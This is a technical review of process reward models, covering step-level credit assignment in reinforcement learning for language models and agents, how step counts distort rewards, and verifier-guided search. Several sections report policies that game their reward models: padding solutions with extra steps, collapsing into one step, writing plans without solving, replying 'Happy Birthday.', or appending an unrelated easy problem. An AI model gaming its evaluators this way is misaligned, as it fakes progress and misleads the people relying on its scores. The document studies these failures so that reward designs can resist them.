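Setlur and colleagues trained models to predict the prover's advantage and tested them on MATH, a set of competition problems, with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Beam search with these predictions was over 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an ORM. It was also 1.5 to 5 times more computationally efficient according to the abstract, but 10 times for the two smaller models and 5 times for the largest according to the results section. Beam search on Q alone needed about eight times as much computation to reach the same accuracy.

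The choice of prover mattered as the theory predicts. For the smallest model, Best of 4 worked better as the prover than Best of 2 or Best of 32. The 27-billion-parameter model gained more with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with itself.

In reinforcement learning, progress rewards raised the test accuracy of the two smaller models more than 7% above what outcome rewards achieved, and matched the accuracy of outcome rewards with about a sixth of the samples. The best prover for both models was the 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, which the trained policies soon surpassed.

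Progress rewards also affected what the policies explored. Unlike an outcome reward, a progress reward encourages a step that brought the prover closer to an answer even if the solution failed. Setlur and colleagues drew up to 128 samples per problem and counted how often at least one was right. With 64 or more samples, the policy trained on outcomes did worse than the model it had started from, a sign that its attempts had become too similar. The policy trained on progress did better than the outcome-trained policy at every sample count. Combined with beam search, it also solved problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

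These are large gains over the earlier 1–2%, but they all come from mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and the starting models could already solve some of those problems.

### When the policy never succeeds

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, removed that last condition. Their task gives a model a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and asks for the path from the centre to a named endpoint. When the graph had ten branches of ten nodes, their 1.5-billion-parameter model never found the path. They tried outcome rewards, progress rewards, VinePPO (which estimates each step's advantage by restarting the current policy), and a method that trains the model to succeed at least once in several attempts. All four left the success rate at zero.

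VinePPO's restarts never succeeded, so every advantage it estimated was zero. Progress rewards fail in the same way if the prover cannot solve the task either.

Prakash and Buvanesh therefore tried provers based on two models that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. About 50% and 60% of the steps now had non-zero advantages, but the policy still did not learn, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. The researchers believe the provers were too different from the policy. The provers may instead have been too strong by the standard of Setlur and colleagues. Each prover took the best of four attempts, and if every graph were equally hard, even the weaker model would succeed at least once in four attempts over 98% of the time (1 − 0.35⁴).

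When the researchers mixed in easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, the model learned the hard task from outcome rewards alone. Graphs that were too easy did not help. With only two branches, the model learned to look at two branches and then answer, and with paths of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly. A mixture of all the sizes also worked, so a developer does not have to know in advance which difficulty is right.

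The test covers one small model and one artificial task, and the researchers had to write their own version of progress rewards, using restarts instead of a trained predictor. All the methods worked on graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%, so a broken implementation is unlikely to explain the result. The result fits what Setlur and colleagues say about weak and strong provers, and it shows how hard it can be to find a prover of intermediate strength when the policy has no successes of its own.

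### Judging the steps of agents

Agents make the three meanings harder to separate, because a tool call can be valid and useless, or fail for reasons outside the agent's control. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had experts label 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories. Five models had produced the trajectories on 200 tasks, which ranged from answering questions with web searches to customer service. The experts used three labels:

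- **+1** for a step that is correct and clearly advances the task, for example by reducing uncertainty or correcting an earlier error.
- **0** for a reasonable step with little effect, such as a redundant restatement or a valid link that returns an error page.
- **−1** for a step that is wrong or harmful, such as inventing evidence, breaking a rule, or repeating a failed action without changing the approach.

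The scale combines correctness with a rough human judgement of progress. The restated question gets a 0. The clean file could get a +1 because it reduces uncertainty, or a 0 if the labeller sees it as exploration with little effect. The false formula gets a −1 and its correction a +1, even if the model needed the false formula to find the right one.

Under a further rule, every later step that depends on a wrong step also gets a −1, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. If the booking agent misread the date, a correctly formed search for the wrong day would count as an error. This prevents a model from earning credit for careful work based on a mistake, and it makes the labels more consistent. Two experts independently agreed on 89.1% of the steps. But the label also depends on earlier steps, so a judge that sees only the current step cannot reproduce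 it.

Fan and colleagues then had 20 language models label the same trajectories. The best, a version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, matched the experts on 81.6% of steps and found the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 65.8% of trajectories. The two models whose mistakes the researchers examined in detail gave too many +1 labels and had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labeled as progress. Whether a search was worthwhile often depends on what the agent does with the result. The models had access to the rest of the trajectory and still made these mistakes, so a model that scores steps as they happen would probably do worse.

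Overall accuracy barely reflects this weakness, because neutral steps make up only 2.6% to 10.2% of the steps in each part of the benchmark. A judge that never used the label 0 would lose only a few points. The mistake matters more in training, where penalizing a policy for every search without a result discourages it from searching, and rewarding it for every harmless action encourages it to add unnecessary steps.

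*ToolPRMBench* avoids the neutral category by pairing a correct action with a plausible wrong one. Neutral steps are only part of the difficulty, because many open models and PRMs built for mathematics or web browsing still struggled to exceed 55% accuracy on these pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

Even imperfect step labels can help with selection. On GAIA, a set of research tasks, Fan and colleagues had each judge choose among eight trajectories. DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode, the best judge at this, reached 56.6% accuracy when it chose by predicted outcome and 64.2% when it used step labels to choose among the trajectories it had predicted to succeed. The combination beat outcome prediction alone for all five judges tested. However, the percentages fit a set of 53 tasks, so DeepSeek's gain would be only four tasks, and the gains of the five judges would range from one task to eight.

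### Promise and progress in one model

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, argue that correctness is the wrong target for agents. An agent that clicks the wrong button can often go back, so the click costs little. They train a PRM on what they call promise, which is Q, and progress, which is the advantage. Their training loss has two parts:

L = L_Q + β · L_A

L_Q is the error in the predicted Q of each step. L_A is the error in the predicted change from one step to the next, and β sets the weight of L_A.

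Their argument for the second part uses the example of an agent that has to log in before it can post a comment. Opening the login page takes the agent away from the page with the comment box, but it is a necessary step. The example is a good objection to scoring a step by how close it seems to bring the agent to the goal. It is a weaker objection to Q, because a policy that knows how to log in has at least as good a chance of success from the login page as it had before opening it.

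The second part also adds less than the name suggests. A model that predicted every Q perfectly would also get the changes in Q between steps right, so L_A would be zero. L_A therefore gives the model no new target, but it increases the penalty for errors in the difference between neighbouring steps. At selection time, the model still gives each step a single score, an estimate of Q.

In a simulated web shop, with a 3-billion-parameter policy and the widest beam search, the method reached a success rate of 76.0%, compared with 54.5% for a PRM that gave each step the final reward of its trajectory and 57.0% for an ORM. In BabyAI, a grid world, its lead over that PRM was under one point. Xi and colleagues report that performance fell when they removed L_A.

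Part of the lead comes from better labels. Xi and colleagues estimate Q without restarts, using complete trajectories and the model's predictions for neighbouring steps. PRMs with labels from restarts reached 70.5% in the web shop, much closer to 76.0%, but needed 1.9 times as many sampled tokens.

Measuring a step's advantage takes many restarts because advantages are usually small. If the chance of success is near one half, measuring a change of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.025 takes about 800 restarts from before the step and 800 from after it. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) concludes that measuring the effect of a single step in a coding task is not feasible in practice. It also finds that methods that assign blame without replaying the task rely heavily on evidence from later steps.

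Other methods avoid restarts. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) derives step advantages by comparing a policy trained with reinforcement learning to its reference policy, so it needs no separate reward model. *ViStep-RL* (2026) measures progress against a list of subgoals that a program can verify. An agent that loses a subgoal and regains it gets no net reward, and each error carries a penalty equal to the reward for an average subgoal. Such a list makes progress easy to measure, but exploration, like opening the clean file, earns no reward unless the list includes a subgoal for it.

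### Are step labels necessary in principle?

If every kind of step score has problems, developers might prefer to collect only outcomes. In their main theorem, Jia and colleagues prove that learning from the total reward of each trajectory is statistically no harder than learning from a reward for each step of the same trajectories, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps H.

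The method behind the theorem searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. Any algorithm designed for step rewards can then use the result. With n trajectories, the error in a policy's estimated reward is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

where |R| is the number of candidate functions, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and C measures coverage. C is the largest ratio between how often the policy in question takes a step in some state and how often the data contains that step in that state.

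Matching the total rewards of many trajectories limits how wrong a reward function can be on single steps. In one trajectory, a reward function could be 0.3 too high on one step and 0.3 too low on another and still match the total. But when many trajectories pass through the same state, different beginnings combine with different endings, and errors that cancel in one combination will not generally cancel in the others. All the totals can therefore match only if the errors before and after the shared state are small or offset each other consistently.

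The theorem assumes that the data is already collected and covers the relevant steps, that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, and that the true reward function is among the candidates. Each of these assumptions can fail for language-model agents.

Coverage is the most doubtful assumption. The argument depends on different trajectories meeting in the same state, but a language model's state is usually the whole text so far, so trajectories that differ once never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues note that coverage of steps then becomes coverage of whole trajectories. Suppose that at each of 20 steps the best policy always takes one of two options and the data contains each option half the time. C is 2 if the state does not depend on earlier choices, but 2²⁰, or about a million, if the state contains the full history. Data with no successful trajectories, as in the graph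 task, is an extreme case of poor coverage.

Success is also not always the sum of the step results. In some tasks one bad step makes the whole attempt fail, so the outcome is the product of the step results. Ren and Xie (2026) prove in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that learning such tasks from outcomes can require a number of trajectories that grows like 2ᴴ, even with good coverage. Many proofs and programs are close to this case.

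When the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, the number of trajectories needed to learn from outcomes alone and come within ε of the best total reward grows like H⁴/ε², where H is the number of steps. No algorithm can improve on that rate. Doubling the number of steps can therefore require sixteen times as many trajectories for the same ε, so although the growth is polynomial, the number can still be large for an agent that takes hundreds of steps. Rewarding each step lowers the error bound by a factor of H.

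Agents in training also collect new data as they learn, which the original theorem does not cover. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that outcomes alone are often sufficient in this setting too, under similar assumptions. But it also describes a two-step task in which the number of attempts needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with the number of features that describe the reward, while the number needed to learn from step rewards grows roughly with the square of the number of features.

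Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical gap between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from the algorithms, not from a lack of information in the outcomes. That is plausible for a robot that keeps returning to the same few positions. But for an agent whose state is its entire history, the missing coverage explains the gap equally well, and a better algorithm would not fix the coverage.

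## How the number of steps distorts training rewards

A developer who trains a policy on step scores also has to choose how to combine them into one reward. The policy usually sets its own step boundaries, so if the reward depends on the number of steps, the policy can increase it by writing more or fewer steps without getting better at the task.

### Four ways to combine step scores

Suppose a solution has 19 steps, one of them wrong, and a judge scores each correct step 1 and the wrong one 0. The policy then learns to spell out its arithmetic, which spreads the same solution over 39 steps, still with one mistake. In both versions, the chance of success is 0.5 at the start and 0 at the end.

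| Combined reward | 19 steps | 39 steps | What the policy can exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 18 | 38 | Every extra correct step adds 1 |
| Average | 0.947 | 0.974 | Easy steps dilute the wrong one |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | Leaving out steps that might score badly |
| Sum of the changes in value | −0.5 | −0.5 | Errors in the estimated values |

When step scores are summed, an extra step usually raises the total if most steps score above zero and lowers it if most score below zero, in which case the policy does best to stop early. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call this the "cumulative trap" in *Process Advantage Signal Shaping*. They write that summed step scores in GRPO lead to either inflated length or truncated exploration, depending on the sign of the scores.

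The average rises by only 0.027 in the example, but GRPO can magnify this difference because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. If half the responses in a group score 0.947 and the longer half score 0.974, the shorter ones end up at −1 and the longer ones at +1, just as they would if the gap were ten times as large. A small gain from padding therefore has its greatest effect when the responses are otherwise equally good.

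When a solution's reward is its lowest step score, adding correct steps doesn't raise the reward, but deleting a step can raise it and never lowers it. This gives a short response with nothing to criticise an advantage over a serious attempt at a hard problem.

### Why changes in value cancel

Rewarding each step by its advantage makes the total independent of the segmentation. Write V₀ for the value at the start and V₁ to Vₙ for the values after each of n steps. The advantages add up to

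(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁) = Vₙ − V₀

because every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the policy splits the second step at a point where the value is V′, then V₂ − V₁ becomes (V′ − V₁) + (V₂ − V′), which is the same number. The booking agent's total of 0.6 would therefore be the same in sixty steps as in six.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved a more general result in 1999, known as potential-based reward shaping. This method adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where the potential Φ can be any function of the state and γ discounts later rewards. With γ = 1, the addition is the change in Φ. *TACO* (2026), a method for training agents that use tools, restates the proof. If Φ is zero once the task has ended, the discounted additions over a whole trajectory sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The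 policy doesn't affect the starting state, so the additions shift every policy's expected total reward by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. This holds even if Φ is a poor estimate of value, though a poor choice can slow learning.

In practice the cancellation is easy to break. If a developer rewards gains in value and ignores losses, an agent can earn extra reward by losing a subgoal and regaining it. Standardising the scores step by step also breaks the cancellation, because subtracting an average once per step makes the number of steps matter again. *TACO* applies its process signal to whole trajectories under GRPO's normalisation, with a potential that only approximates the value. It therefore uses the 1999 result to argue that the form of its reward is sound, but does not claim that the guarantee holds end to end.

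In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict h(t), the probability that step t makes the solution unrecoverable if all earlier steps were sound. The reward for the step is log(1 − h(t)). Because the steps' chances of being sound multiply, their rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated chance that the whole solution is right. A step with a 0.81 chance of being sound gets the same reward as two steps with a 0.9 chance each, so if the model's estimates are consistent in this way, the policy gains nothing by splitting or merging steps.

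Zhang and colleagues derive this reward from potential-based shaping. But their runs without checked answers have no outcome reward, so the shaping terms are the whole reward, and they do not cancel at the end. The policy therefore maximises the model's estimate of success, and the 1999 guarantee does not cover errors in that estimate.

The cancellation also applies only to the total. The step boundaries still determine which parts of the text get credit, and if a step contains both a good move and a bad one, the credit for both is based on the step's net change in value.

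### The model that plans and never solves

*Stop Summation* shows how summing step rewards affects training. It trained a PRM on the human step labels collected by Lightman and colleagues, then used the PRM's scores as rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model. The paper includes one response from the training, an attempt to rotate a complex number around a point. The first three of the response's nine steps plan the solution, and the other six carry it out.

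The PRM reasonably scored the planning steps between 0.75 and 0.99 and the wrong steps below zero. In the sum form, training credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The first planning step received 2.54, the first solving step −0.17, and the first wrong step −1.07, so the update made planning more likely and solving less likely. After such updates on many problems, the model wrote plans and stopped.

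Both runs that used the sum collapsed at training step 25, including one that also rewarded correct final answers on a tenth of the problems. By step 80, their average accuracy on five benchmarks had dropped to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%.

To fix this, *Stop Summation* uses the minimum step score instead of the sum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get none. The method approximates this by reweighting the scores so that low ones count for most of the total. In the rotation example, all nine steps now get negative credit, and the first wrong step gets the most negative (−0.32).

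With the minimum, training remained stable for over 200 steps. The PRM alone brought the model to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% from checking final answers. On one of the benchmarks, the runs with a PRM needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy. Combining the PRM with checked answers on a tenth of the problems gave 53.3%. Nearly all of that last improvement comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems on which accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The averages on the other four benchmarks are almost equal. The combination also did best on two other base models, by smaller margins.

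The minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In every experiment with the PRM alone, the reward eventually rose while the answers got worse, in one case from training step 270. The model had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing at all. *Stop Summation* attributes this to the design of the PRM, which reads from left to right and scores each step without information about whether more steps will follow. The minimum probably makes this kind of hacking easier, since a polite sentence contains no mistake that could lower the score.

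The single enormous step mentioned earlier had a different cause. In one version, the developers subtracted a baseline, the group's average step reward, once for each step in a response. A response with more steps therefore lost more than one with the same total reward but fewer steps, so the model ended up writing everything as one step. Computing the baseline per token avoids this.

### From 19 steps to 39

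Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried an average. Their PRM writes out its reasoning about each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and finishes with a verdict on the whole solution. The policy encloses each of its steps in a tag. One of the rewards they tested was

0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y

where the PRM marks k of the n steps correct, and y is 1 if its verdict is positive and 0 otherwise.

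Under this reward, the number of steps rose steadily, and so did the reward. The model solved one problem in 19 steps after 80 rounds of training but took 39 steps after 270, because it split simple additions into several intermediate calculations. This formula gave the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues tested. Ignoring the step marks and rewarding only the verdict gave an average of 41.1% on three tests.

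The most accurate formula (44.0%) rewarded correct steps in solutions that beat the group's average and penalised incorrect steps in solutions that fell below it. All other steps received no reward or penalty. But without a penalty on the number of steps, this formula led to even more inflation. The PRM often missed mistakes in long solutions and marked nearly every step correct, so a longer bad solution had few steps left to penalise.

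The fourth formula divides each step's reward, +1 or −1, by the number of steps in the solution. It had the opposite effect, and without a penalty the model put its whole solution inside one tag. Rahman and colleagues explain that a single correct step earns the full 1, while several steps earn diluted amounts. The rewards in a fully correct solution of K steps still add up to K × 1/K = 1, but training credits each token only with the rewards for its own step and later ones. In a correct four-step solution, before standardisation, the tokens of the first step get 1 and those of the last get 0.25, whereas in a one-step solution every token gets 1. The formula also subtracts an average from every step's reward, as in the *Stop Summation* run that ended in one giant step.

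### An agent that keeps gathering evidence

Mathematical solutions are short compared with agent tasks. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers with a command line and eight media tools. The model had to choose shots, order them, trim them, or add sound and transitions to a rough version. A language model scored every turn as +1, 0 or −1, and the researchers averaged three of these scores. A different language model and automatic checks scored the finished edit.

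Each training run lasted 50 updates. In one variant, the process reward had a fixed weight of 0.5 alongside the outcome reward. In another, the weight stayed at 0.5 for 20 updates and then fell to zero by update 30. The table gives averages over 81 tasks from films not in the training data.

| Training | Score | Turns per task | Runs that exhausted a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 41.7 | 1.5% |
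| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 45.1 | 0.3% |
| Outcome plus fixed process reward | 0.334 | 82.4 | 44.1% |
| Outcome plus decaying process reward | 0.447 | 56.9 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The model looked at more footage, reasoned at greater length and corrected itself more often, all of which the judge was meant to encourage. But it often used up its budget before committing to a result. On the shot-selection task, the number of turns it took rose from 22.3 before training to 70.4 afterwards, and its score fell from 0.657 to 0.482.

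The judge's instructions may explain this. They tell it to give +1 for new relevant information or a substantive edit and 0 for routine file operations. One more look at the footage could therefore earn a point, while saving the finished edit probably earned none. Only the outcome reward penalized running out of turns. A sum of scores that grows with each turn cannot directly explain the behavior, because Zhao and colleagues compared each turn's score with the scores of other runs at the same turn number and applied the result to that turn alone, so the number of later turns added nothing to it.

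Letting the weight decay kept the early benefits. The largest benefit was on sound and transitions, the longest task, where the score was 0.293 with decay, 0.239 with the fixed weight and 0.201 with outcomes alone. On the three shorter tasks, decay did about as well as outcomes alone (0.568 and 0.559 on average). Runs on the longest task also mixed good and bad turns more than runs on the other tasks did. The judge rated 16.7% of the untrained model's turns on that task as good and 35.8% as bad, and a single score for the whole run gives good and bad turns equal credit.

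These results come from one training run per variant. Zhao and colleagues also chose when to start the decay after seeing where the fixed weight went wrong, so a developer with a new task would have to find the right moment again.

Extra steps can be useful rather than padding. *FALCA* (2026) trained an agent for long web searches with rewards for single turns, segments and the whole trajectory. The agent took more turns and made more searches than one trained in the style of GRPO, and its average score rose from 61.2 to 64.7. In about 66% of the groups of runs in that training, every run had the same outcome reward. GRPO learns nothing from such groups, so the finer rewards supplied information that the outcomes lacked. A rising step count is a sign of reward hacking only if outcomes don't improve with it.

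### Rewards finer or coarser than the decision

Even if a reward ignores the number of steps, the steps it scores may not match the decisions an agent makes. Wang and colleagues call this "resolution mismatch". Suppose a trailer-editing agent makes one decision to inspect all ten clips before choosing any. A judge that scores every tool call scores that decision ten times. If the scores are summed, it counts ten times as much as a decision that takes one call. If the agent instead writes one script that orders, trims and exports the clips, three decisions share a single score.

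Wang and colleagues use the scores to define the units. Their method groups stretches of similar value into chunks and spreads the credit evenly within each chunk, so the policy cannot create a new unit just by adding a tag. It also separately divides the accumulated reward by length to get an average density. The full method improved accuracy over the corresponding GRPO baselines in mathematics and question answering. But averages also have a weakness, as the growth from 19 to 39 steps shows, and a policy might still dilute a bad chunk with easy text.

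Two experiments with agents suggest that scoring every token is too fine-grained. *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the step reward as the logarithm of the ratio between an action's probability under a reward model and its probability under the previous policy. These logarithms add up across tokens, so before standardisation the total doesn't depend on where one turn ends and the next begins. Rewarding single tokens still made training over many turns unstable. With rewards per turn, the agents earned more reward and finished in fewer steps.

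In the other experiment, part of the trailer study, Zhao and colleagues trained their model to match, token by token, a frozen copy of itself that could see the reference answer. The trained model scored 0.277, about the same as with no training. 5% of the turns accounted for 47.4% of the disagreement between model and copy, but only 17.9% of the tokens. Averaging over all tokens may have diluted the signal from the few places where matching the copy would have helped, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

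### Is the formula to blame?

Defenders of step-level rewards can argue that the problem is how developers combine the scores, not the scoring of steps itself. The clearest support comes from *Stop Summation*, where training with the same PRM, policy and problems collapsed at step 25 when the step scores were summed, but produced a much better model when only the minimum score counted. In *ScalePRM*, policies trained with the same PRM produced more and more steps under two formulas and a single step under another. Methods like PRO-CUA compare alternative actions in the same situation and count only their immediate rewards, so there is no total for the policy to inflate.

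In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also avoid adding up scores. They place one reward at the end of the correct opening part of a solution and report better results than with outcome rewards or earlier PRM methods.

The reply doesn't cover every failure. The "Happy Birthday" answers appeared even under the minimum, and the trailer agent ran out of turns without any summing of later scores. Rahman and colleagues also saw reward hacking when they used only the PRM's final verdict and didn't restrict the format. The policy attempted the given problem, then added an unrelated one that it could solve. The PRM's reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, and test accuracy fell to nearly zero. The same trick worked on an ORM after about 400 training steps. In these cases the judge rewarded the wrong thing, and no formula for combining step scores would have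 corrected that. Hacks that take several coordinated steps raise a further problem, which depends on how far ahead the training optimizes.

Most of the successful remedies therefore tie the step scores to the outcome. *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that simply mixing step scores with outcome rewards made the training of search agents severely unstable. Its method instead computes each step's reward as p + o − 1, where p is the step's score between 0 and 1 and o is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A search with a score of 0.8 receives 0.8 in a successful run and −0.2 in a failed one, so a policy cannot gain reward from well-rated searches that lead to a wrong answer. In a successful run, though, another well-rated search still adds to the total reward.

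*PAPO* (2026) standardises process and outcome rewards separately and uses the outcome to stop wrong answers from gaining reward through mistaken scores from the process reward model (PRM). On a set of olympiad problems, training with the PRM alone lengthened responses to about 6,500 tokens while accuracy fell to almost zero. With *PAPO*'s rewards, responses grew to about 4,600 tokens and accuracy rose to 52%.

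Zhang and colleagues provide the main evidence that a better-designed step reward can work without checked answers. On six mathematics tests, training with their reward gave an average accuracy of 48.5%, compared with 36.9% for an ordinary PRM, 42.2% for the minimum step score and 43.7% for checked final answers. Under the ordinary PRM, the policy filled its responses with repetition while its reward rose sharply. This did not happen under their reward. Two competitions with 30 questions each account for about two-thirds of the lead over checked answers. The reward models also had different training objectives, so part of the improvement may come from more accurate scores rather than from how the scores add up.

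## Checking often and keeping the best step: effects on search

When step scores guide a search instead of training, the policy doesn't change, so it cannot learn to pad its solutions. But each check by the verifier (the model that scores the candidates, usually a PRM) can permanently discard a good partial solution, and checking more often gives the verifier more chances to make that mistake.

### Best-of-N, beam search and greedy selection

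Best-of-N, the method Lightman and colleagues used, picks the best of N complete solutions. If the verifier is a PRM, the search also needs a rule for combining each solution's step scores into one number. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared several rules on 23 sets of mathematics problems, with eight solutions per problem. The last step's score gave 72.7% accuracy, and the minimum, average and product all gave about 72%. The sum gave 67.6%, presumably because it favours long solutions, as it does in training.

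Beam search keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions (the beam) after each step. Greedy selection is beam search that keeps only one partial solution.

Suppose a model has to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 99 that are not multiples of 3. It could add the 66 numbers one by one, or it could add all the numbers from 1 to 99 (4,950) and subtract the sum of the multiples of 3 (1,683). The second method is shorter and safer, but a verifier might mark down its first step because it includes numbers that the question excludes.

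| Score after | Adding one by one | Adding everything, then subtracting |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Step 2 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Step 3 | 0.20 (a slip in the addition) | 0.95 (the right answer, 3,267) |

Greedy selection discards the second route after step 1, before its later steps are scored. A beam search of width two keeps both routes and ends with the right answer, as do best-of-2 and a search that makes its first comparison after step 2.

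The mistake comes from the score of 0.60. If the scores had reflected the policy's real chance of finishing each route, the second route would have been ahead from the start. Cinquin and colleagues note that if a PRM ranked all possible next steps correctly by their prospects, greedy selection would be the best strategy.

### A search with an adjustable interval

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, made the verification interval g a setting of the search. Their Variable-Granularity Search keeps B₁ partial solutions (beams) and tries B₂ next steps (branches) from each. It works as follows:

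1. Start with B₁ × B₂ candidates.
2. Score them all and keep the best B₁.
3. Extend each of these by g − 1 steps without any check.
4. Write B₂ alternative versions of the step after that.
5. Go back to the scoring and repeat until the solutions are complete.

With g = 1 there is no unchecked extension, and the method is ordinary beam search. With g equal to the full length L of a solution, Chen and colleagues describe it as equivalent to best-of-N. Their cost model counts

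verifier calls = B₁ · B₂ · L/g

generated steps = B₁ · (g − 1 + B₂) · L/g

For a solution of 12 steps, with two beams and two branches, this gives:

| Interval g | Rounds of checking | Verifier calls | Generated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 48 | 48 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| 12 | 1 | 4 | 26 |

Longer intervals reduce the amount of generation as well as verification, because the search extends only the two survivors. The last row also shows that the procedure is only loosely equivalent to best-of-N. It writes two long solutions that branch only at the end, whereas four independent solutions would take 48 generated steps. The separate best-of-N runs in the paper used about as much compute as beam search.

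Chen and colleagues tested the method on MATH500 and on 90 AIME problems, treating a double line break as the end of a step. Their strongest policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, did best on MATH500 with g = 3, which beat g = 1 by about 4 points. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family did best with g = 2 and got worse at g = 4. Llama-3.2-3B, a general model not specially trained in mathematics, needed a check after every step. Chen and colleagues infer that a strong policy can write several correct steps in a row, so the search can use its computation for something other than checks. That is plausible, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a much larger verifier than the other two policies.

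The 4 points are also near the top of the range. In another test, the researchers chose the interval for each difficulty level on 250 separate problems and then applied it to MATH500. The adjusted search beat beam search by 3.1 points with 64 solutions per problem, 0.8 with 128 and 1.6 with 256. It beat a variant of beam search that explores more diverse solutions by under one point each time, or at most five problems out of 500. The reduction in computation is more convincing, since the adjusted search used 41% to 49% less than beam search.

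Many checks add little, possibly because line breaks divide the text too finely. As evidence that the divisions are too fine, Chen and colleagues point out that with one PRM, more than half of the scores two steps apart differed by less than 1% of the score range. This evidence is indirect because a search compares rival candidates at the same point, and their scores can be very different even if the score changes slowly along each path.

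The effect of problem difficulty is unclear. On the hardest levels of MATH500, the search often needed an interval of 1 or 2 to stay within 95% of the accuracy at g = 1, at least with a small budget. AIME problems are harder still, yet all three policies tended to do better on them with sparser checks when the budget was medium or large. Chen and colleagues suggest that wider exploration helps on AIME, or that the PRM's scores are less useful there.

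Three policies of at most 7 billion parameters, all tested on mathematics, are too little evidence to conclude that much stronger models need hardly any checks. A search can also discard a bad paragraph and lose only the computation used to write it, whereas an agent that takes three steps without a check may already have bought the wrong ticket. The best interval between checks probably depends on the policy, the verifier and the budget in these settings too, so a developer has to measure it.

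### What early checks can save

With a perfect verifier, frequent checks greatly reduce the number of steps the policy has to generate. Suppose each step is right half the time, a solution needs 12 right steps, and the policy rewrites everything since the last check until the verifier accepts it. With a check every g steps, on average each stretch takes 2ᵍ attempts and the whole solution takes 12 · 2ᵍ generated steps. That is 24 steps with g = 1, 96 with g = 3 and 49,152 with g = 12. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that choosing step by step can be exponentially faster than judging complete outputs if the verifier gives the exact value of every partial output.

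Real verifiers have brought much smaller gains. An appendix to *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, reports results for greedy selection with eight candidates per step. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the results are averaged over seven tests.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One solution, no verifier | 57.4% |
| Majority vote among eight solutions | 62.5% |
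| Greedy selection, 7-billion-parameter PRM | 63.5% |
| Best-of-8, 72-billion-parameter ORM | 66.5% |
| Greedy selection, 72-billion-parameter PRM | 66.6% |
| At least one of eight solutions right | 72.8% |

Checking every step therefore scored 0.1 points higher than a single check at the end by a model of the same size. The Qwen team notes that the highest-scoring step may not be correct. Their PRM also scores a step's correctness rather than its chance of leading to the right answer, so even a correct step may not lead there. They suggest searches that can backtrack, or verifiers that estimate that chance.

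Cinquin and colleagues got a similar result with the 7-billion-parameter PRM from the same team and a different policy. Best-of-8 scored 72.7%, beam search about 72%, and greedy selection 71.6% with six candidates per step and 71.2% with twenty. Only greedy selection was statistically significantly worse than best-of-8, but both step-level methods generated considerably more text. At least one of the eight solutions was right on 79.8% of the problems, so on about 7% of them the policy produced a right answer that the PRM did not pick.

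Part of the reason is that the PRM was less reliable early in a solution. Its scores correlated with the correctness of the final answer at about 0.5 near the end but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. A step-by-step search uses those early scores to make decisions it cannot reverse, whereas best-of-N can ignore them. The result comes from one policy with one PRM, and a verifier with better early scores might reverse the ranking.

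### Over-optimisation

A larger search is more likely to find a good step, but also more likely to find a bad step that the verifier overrates. A search that always takes the top-scoring step will then choose the bad one, a problem called over-optimisation. In an invented example, the verifier scores one bad step in twenty above every good step. If four of the candidates are bad, the chance that at least one of them outscores every good step is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If 32 are bad, it is about 81%.

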